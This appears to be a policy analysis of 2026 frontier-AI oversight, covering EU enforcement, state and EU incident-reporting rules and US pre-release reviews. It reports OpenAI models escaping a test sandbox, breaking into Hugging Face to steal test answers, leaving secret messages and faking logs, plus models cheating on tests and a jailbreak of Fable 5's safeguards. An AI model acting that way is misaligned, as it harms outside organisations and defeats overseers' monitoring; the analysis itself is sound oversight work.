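In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. During tests that summer, models from both companies had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

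By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. No fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall under these powers has been reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, but Cornelißen does not describe the tests as an AI Office evaluation under Article 92.

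The October requests raise the question of how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, which also affects whether it can block a release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before they go on the market. The Commission's view that providers' duties cover a model's whole life, which it repeated to Soares, is consistent with this. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar interviewed in the same article, pointed out that the AI Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the powers apply before then, while a model is still in testing. The Act also exempts research, although Bloomberg's sources thought the summer's incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

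If the Commission is right, it could examine the hacking model in February and try to stop a March launch, so its power would work as a release gate. Under the narrower reading, the Commission would have to wait until the company had started selling the model or using it in some other way that counts as placing it on the market.

Even a successful order might achieve little by itself. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can shut down the model and say it now uses a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators check whether companies keep the promises they made in the code, and specify the safeguards they may require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed a safety problem.

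## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

Officials can act on a dangerous model only if they learn that something has gone wrong with it, so California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report certain incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California officials took the view that their state's reporting law did not cover the breach, though many people would expect such a law to do so.

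### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
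4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), first published by the legal site Lawfare.

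Under this definition, the theft of a model is not an incident unless someone gets hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the hacking model's weights and kept them for later, the developer would not have to report it. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition that also counts property damage after a theft of weights, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

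The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Arnold and Llerena interpret it as requiring harm on that scale. Their reading is slightly open to dispute because the clause does not repeat the figures, but an attack that injures three people would hardly mean that a risk of killing more than 50 had materialised.

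The EU's category is wider. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

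Suppose a criminal uses the hacking model as an adviser, shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In the EU this would probably be a serious incident, because the model indirectly led to a death. In California it probably would not be a critical safety incident, and might not be even if 100 patients died. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, the model did not deceive its developer, and helping a human hacker falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

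The EU code of practice also sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list such breaches separately, so a company that has not signed the code might dispute whether it had to report one.

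### Deadlines, contents and readers

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers of any size; members of the public may also report | Frontier developers of any size | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
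| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer knows that an incident has occurred | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Required contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the provider's response; later, a root-cause analysis |
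| Who may see it | State officials, who may pass it to the legislature, the governor, other agencies or the federal government; exempt from the public records law | State officials, who may share it within government | AI Office and national authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |

California sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and the first three kinds require that someone has already been harmed, so it will mostly help when that harm could spread.

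Only the EU code requires a developer to keep officials informed after its first report. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A Californian developer may amend its first report if it learns more, but does not have to.

California's emergency office must review every report from a developer, but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule would then not need to report the same event to California.

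Suppose that the developer of the hacking model has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it establishes that it has lost control of several copies of the model. The copies have attacked a hospital in Lyon, injuring two patients whose treatment stopped, and more patients are in danger.

| Latest date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Tell an appropriate authority about the danger to patients, under California's 24-hour rule |
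| Wednesday 3 March | Send the AI Office an initial report, if the attack has disrupted critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Report to New York's office |
| Saturday 6 March | Send the AI Office an initial report, if the disruption is reversible but the attack is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services |
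| Saturday 3 April | Update the AI Office, if the first report went in on 6 March and the incident is still unresolved |
| Wednesday 30 June | Send the AI Office a final report, if the developer resolves the incident on 1 May |

By mid-March the AI Office should have an account of the chain of events, the harm and the developer's plans, while California may have only a few sentences.

If the hospital switches to paper records in time and no patient is harmed, the European five-day deadline still applies, but reports to California and New York are not required unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that meets the fourth definition. The dispute in July 2026 was about this kind of case, an attack on an outside organisation in which nobody was hurt.

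### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and was supposed to keep the models in an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

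On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It had already detected and stopped the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing.

No one was physically injured, and the financial harm seems to have been limited. When OpenAI made its announcement, it was still unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

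In late August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation, which found that about 700 agents (separate running copies of the models) had taken part in the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

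The activity in May shows why it matters when a reporting period starts. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Because noticing odd activity is not the same as discovering an incident, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither state could have required a report. All three laws use the same definitions, so the analysis would have been the same under each.

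The breach does not fit the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena therefore examined the elements of the fourth kind and concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

The models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got round the company's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena also saw a more innocent reading, in which the models just used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The definition covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving Hugging Face would not count.

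The August investigation makes this element much easier to show. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers use activity logs to monitor their models, so faking them is close to a clear case of using deception to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could still dispute what the agents were trying to achieve, because a model's intention is hard to establish. On the published evidence, though, the element is probably met.

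The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The breach began in an evaluation, but "this behavior" means using deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that hacking includes getting past security controls, so the test was designed to elicit that too. This argument is weaker when applied to the faked logs, because the test was not measuring the ability to hide from the people running it.

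The hardest element to meet is that the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more dangerous, so greater hacking ability cannot be enough by itself. They also think an intrusion that does little damage is a long way from an event that kills or injures more than 50 people.

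There is also a reasonable case for answering yes. The definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, and the breach involved two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The damage was small, but this element concerns risk, and one could argue that the breach showed that a large attack was materially more likely than people had thought. The statute does not set a baseline for measuring the increase or define how large a "material" increase is. A careful official could decide either way, so "arguably no" seems about right, though the August findings bring it closer to yes.

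Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, was less tentative. He told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. That is correct for the first three kinds of incident but contestable for the fourth, and Snow said it before METR and Redwood published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but unlike most cybersecurity incidents, this breach involved a model faking its logs.

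The findings also raise the question of when the 15 days began, which the statute does not resolve. If OpenAI became convinced only in late August that the breach qualified, it could argue that the period began then. The state could answer that OpenAI had discovered the incident in July but misclassified it.

Some press accounts gave a different reason why OpenAI did not have to report, but they described the law's exclusion for evaluations too broadly. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. If the models had injured someone after escaping from the same test, OpenAI would have had to report it as a loss of control.

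Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. No public finding has followed on whether OpenAI owed the state a report.

The emergency office's first annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office keeps to its view, California's first official account of frontier AI incidents could leave out the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of the year.

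### What the EU rules would have required

If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU code, which OpenAI had signed, required the company to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its models were involved. OpenAI knew this by 21 July at the latest, so the report was due by 26 July. OpenAI would not have had to decide whether its models had meant to deceive it or whether the risk of a catastrophe had grown.

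A company might still dispute whether the breach was "serious". A company that was not a signatory could also cite the AI Act's definition and argue that nobody had died, Hugging Face was not critical infrastructure and the damage was modest. That argument might fail if personal data had been stolen, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right.

A larger doubt is how far the Act applies to a model still in testing. In any case, the Commission could not yet enforce these duties in July, and it did not formally demand information until about three months after the attack.

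An EU report would have been far more useful than a Californian one. Arnold and Llerena list questions people needed answered to judge how worrying the breach was, several of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They include how hard it was to escape from the test environment, whether the instructions pushed the models towards cheating, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the activity, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The EU code asks for the chain of events, the company's response and, eventually, a root-cause analysis that covers any failure of safeguards. OpenAI could have met California's requirements with the date, a few sentences describing the event, the reason it qualified and a note that it involved internal use.

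### Reports that arrive after the harm

When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that prompt reports were essential for telling the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". It wanted the government to be able to respond if models developed advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. Yet three of the four kinds of incident the law covers require harm to have occurred already, and the authorities would probably hear about a death caused by a model even without an AI law.

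Only the fourth category can give a warning before anyone is hurt, and it is also the hardest to apply. A developer has to judge whether the model was deceptive, what the test was designed to elicit and whether catastrophic risk has increased, and it often cannot do so until after a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that the law expects a developer to have this information before it reports, when the purpose of a report is to produce it.

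Other dangerous industries also collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. It lists seven basic decisions in designing a reporting system, one of which is how far a risk must have materialised to be reported. Under a rule that counted near misses, the Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable.

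California has considered a broader definition before. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft of a model, and a critical failure of a model's controls. New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar list. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That is plausible, since OpenAI's controls failed and the agents did things nobody had asked for, but someone would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. The state would not have had to prove deception, and theft would have been reportable even if nobody was injured.

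The Hugging Face breach was one of several similar incidents. Since July, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone undisclosed. KQED observed in July that a company's silence does not show that its models have stayed under control. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the definition is so narrow, an absence of reports could mean that no incidents have happened, that those that happened fell below the threshold, or that companies are ignoring the law.

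### The case for a narrow trigger

Every extra reportable event takes up a company's time, when the same engineers may be trying to stop an attack. That burden is a weak objection to a short notice like California's, which requires only a few facts, but a stronger objection to a detailed early report like the EU's. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a simple notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over. They also suggest that legislators define reportable events broadly when the reporting duty is light and narrowly when it is more onerous.

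A broad trigger could also overwhelm officials. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, submitted a screenshot of a fake version. If every such trick were reportable, developers would file thousands of reports, and a small state office might overlook an important one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

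Periodic reports would help, because a developer could describe minor events together every few months and report only the worst ones immediately. Officials with rulemaking power could also stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understood it well. But rulemaking can be slow. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report.

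The most serious worry is that companies will test less. If they must report any dangerous behaviour they find, and reports bring investigators and bad publicity, they have a reason not to look for it. The exclusion in the fourth category seems designed to prevent this. Developers can test whether their models will deceive them without having to report every test in which a model does.

Arnold and Llerena mainly propose a minimum testing requirement, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by examining their models less carefully. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. The voluntary system has a similar flaw, since a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI has faced an investigation and demands from members of Congress partly because people know what happened. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would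 at least make it risky to keep quiet as well.

These replies leave some reasons for caution, but they suggest a better threshold for prompt reporting. A law could require prompt notice when a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, or when someone steals a model's weights. Both are easier to establish than deception or increased catastrophic risk, and neither should happen often enough to overwhelm the office receiving the reports. An ordinary test in which a model cheats but stays inside the test environment could wait for a periodic report. This rule would have discouraged OpenAI from letting its models hack outsiders, but not from testing their hacking ability.

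More reports will achieve little if nobody can follow them up. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often learn only after an incident which details matter. They also want states to share information with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security, and with companies that may have the same vulnerabilities. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows the EU's AI Office to share some of what it receives where the EU and another country have agreed on confidentiality.

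### Proposals to change the law

A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It proposed duties on monitoring and cybersecurity during development, neither of which would by itself make the Hugging Face breach a reportable incident. Monitoring would still improve reporting, because a developer cannot report what it fails to notice, and Hugging Face had stopped this attack before OpenAI knew whose models were behind it.

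Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. Its preamble refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents working alone or together to defeat companies' security. The order directed state agencies to speed up the new laws on AI auditors and to recommend further measures by 16 November. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, expanded incident reporting and "kill switches" (ways to shut a model down) among the topics. The order did not itself impose a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

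The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after the deadline. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, whose own official had told the Assembly in August that the breach was below the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

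- the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards
- companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- developers should report more kinds of safety incident
- developers should have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

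The list does not specify which incidents developers would have to report. If the reporting proposal only adds a fifth category that also depends on "materially increased" risk, the next company in OpenAI's position could make the same arguments. The other proposals would change the law more. An emergency shutdown order would let the state stop a model that is already in use, which SB 53 does not allow. State standards could become a condition of release if developers had to pass the independent tests before launch. Only two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability and yearly audits.

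None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another executive order the following week. The order would let agencies begin their administrative work before the bills pass, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

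California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to bring it into force immediately. Until then, a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone can still argue that it doesn't have to report the incident to California.

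## US federal review of models before release

In June 2026 the federal government forced two models off the market without any new law, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back a third. California is still debating whether to give itself an emergency shutdown power.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026), both interventions stem from Mythos, a model that Anthropic disclosed on 7 April and declined to release. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test it took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, which would give attackers with such a tool ample time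 to break in.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after officials had argued for weeks about how mandatory its testing programme should be. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

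Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

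The 30 days run before the release to partners, and the order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. If the developer of the hacking model gives it to the government on 1 March, officials could test it until the end of the month, selected banks and power companies could use it in April, and everyone else might get it in May. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of government access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

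The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify, even though the state laws and the EU code both deal with biological weapons. But a model that gives expert hacking advice to a criminal could well qualify, although SB 53 probably does not cover that case.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protection is limited, because it prevents officials from relying on that section to create such a requirement but does not remove their powers under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a developer could not use it to contest the NSA's decision about a model.

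The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing. It warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it did not have to rely on voluntary participation.

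### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

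On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed an "individually-validated license" before it could give any foreign national access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license. The export restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone worldwide.

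The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces them to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but its argument is still relevant, because a recall achieves little if attackers can do the same thing with a model still on sale.

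The directive's legal basis was doubtful. US export rules let the Commerce Department send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials have used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

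Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. The second is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

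Neither provision settles whether using a model online is an export. Export law treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer who copies a model's weights for a foreign colleague has probably released technology, but a customer who uses the model online sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

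The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distil the model by training its own on the answers, so access might slowly transfer the technology. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, also challenged the order.

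The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 30 June the department withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

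By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. DW reported that Lutnick's letter linked the end of the restrictions to commitments by Anthropic. The company publicly promised to give government testers expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. Commerce had therefore used a compulsory licence to help secure a commitment to the kind of review that the June order calls voluntary.

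### GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

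Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Although OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's summary of an account in The Information.

The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI described a looser process in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. It called the step voluntary and short-term, and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

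The government's request held back a model that OpenAI's own release policy would apparently have allowed to launch more widely. The company had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

Over the next two weeks, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. No official cited a law that required OpenAI to wait.

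A week later, the Hugging Face breach, in which copies of GPT-5.6 Sol got out of an internal OpenAI test, brought a danger to light. Reviewing which customers may use a model, and with what safeguards, does little to address that danger.

### The framework of August

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the deadline in the order, but had still not published it more than two months later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether a developer that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments.

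The June order shows what the framework was supposed to contain, but not what the agencies and companies agreed to. For example, it doesn't include a procedure for when officials find a serious problem on day 29. They might ask for more time, ask the developer to add safeguards, or hand over their results and let the company decide.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers and would let developers train their models to the test. These risks do not justify keeping the procedure secret. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not require agencies to hide the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners or the consequences of a bad result.

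### Is it a licence?

Critics with different politics have called the arrangement licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created such a regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

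The White House denies that companies need federal permission to release models. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", an official answered that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

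Lutnick's June letter comes close to the definition of a licence, since it made Anthropic get a public authority's permission. It explicitly required a licence, backed by penalties. Unlike an ordinary licence, it came three days after the launch and formally restricted only foreign users. But in practice Anthropic could not put Fable 5 back on the market until the department relented, so these two models required permission for those 18 days.

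The official was talking about GPT-5.6, where the White House has a stronger argument. OpenAI had no known legal duty to obtain permission, so the request was not a licence in the strict sense. But it worked as a release gate, because OpenAI treated it as a condition and launched widely only after officials had finished testing.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could in practice have refused. The Center for American Progress sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and Lutnick's call to Altman supports that view. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI may have cooperated willingly and also known that refusing might have consequences.

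"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to these models in June and July. It is less clear that the term describes a lasting system covering every frontier model. The best evidence would come from a developer declining the review and launching a covered model anyway. The critics would be right about the framework if the government stopped the launch, and the White House would be right if nothing happened.

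### Compared with a statutory licence

Even people who want the government to be able to stop dangerous models object to how it did so. A law could create a licence with clear rules, as medicines law does for new drugs.

| | Well-designed statutory licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published in advance | None published | None published |
| Who decides | A regulator that the law names | Commerce Secretary | Several offices, with no clear final authority |
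| Time limit | A deadline for the decision | None; lifted after 18 days | None; public launch after 13 days |
| Reasons | Written, with the evidence as far as secrecy allows | None in the letter; Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence | General security concerns |
| Appeal | To a court or tribunal | No special procedure; *Legion Legaltech* challenged the order in court | No formal decision to appeal against |

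Without published criteria, a developer cannot know what to fix before a launch. Anthropic warned that if a narrow way around a model's safeguards were enough to justify a recall, that standard would stop nearly every new frontier model, because no developer can yet make safeguards perfect. Other companies could not tell whether the government would apply the standard to them.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Just Security noted that it was unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic's models. This does not prove retaliation, and the treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests a wider concern about hacking. But published reasons would have made it easier to check whether the government was retaliating. The Center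 for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other.

The informal approach has the advantage of speed. Congress had passed no law that let anyone recall an AI model, and waiting for one would have been reckless if the Amazon report had revealed a serious danger. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The government also lifted its restrictions within weeks, while a formal licensing authority might have taken months to review each model.

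A statute could preserve much of that speed by allowing an emergency restriction that expires unless officials justify it. The Center for American Progress suggests a similar temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic said on the day of the recall that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and by late June both Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify its reviews, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

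### The White House accord

In late September the administration added commitments that apply whether or not a company is about to release a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

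These auditors will start work well before the ones Illinois requires from 2028, but the December commitments have no legal force, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments makes a launch depend on an auditor's approval. The commitments resemble the continuing duties in state law more than the reviews of June and July. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

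### The Senate draft

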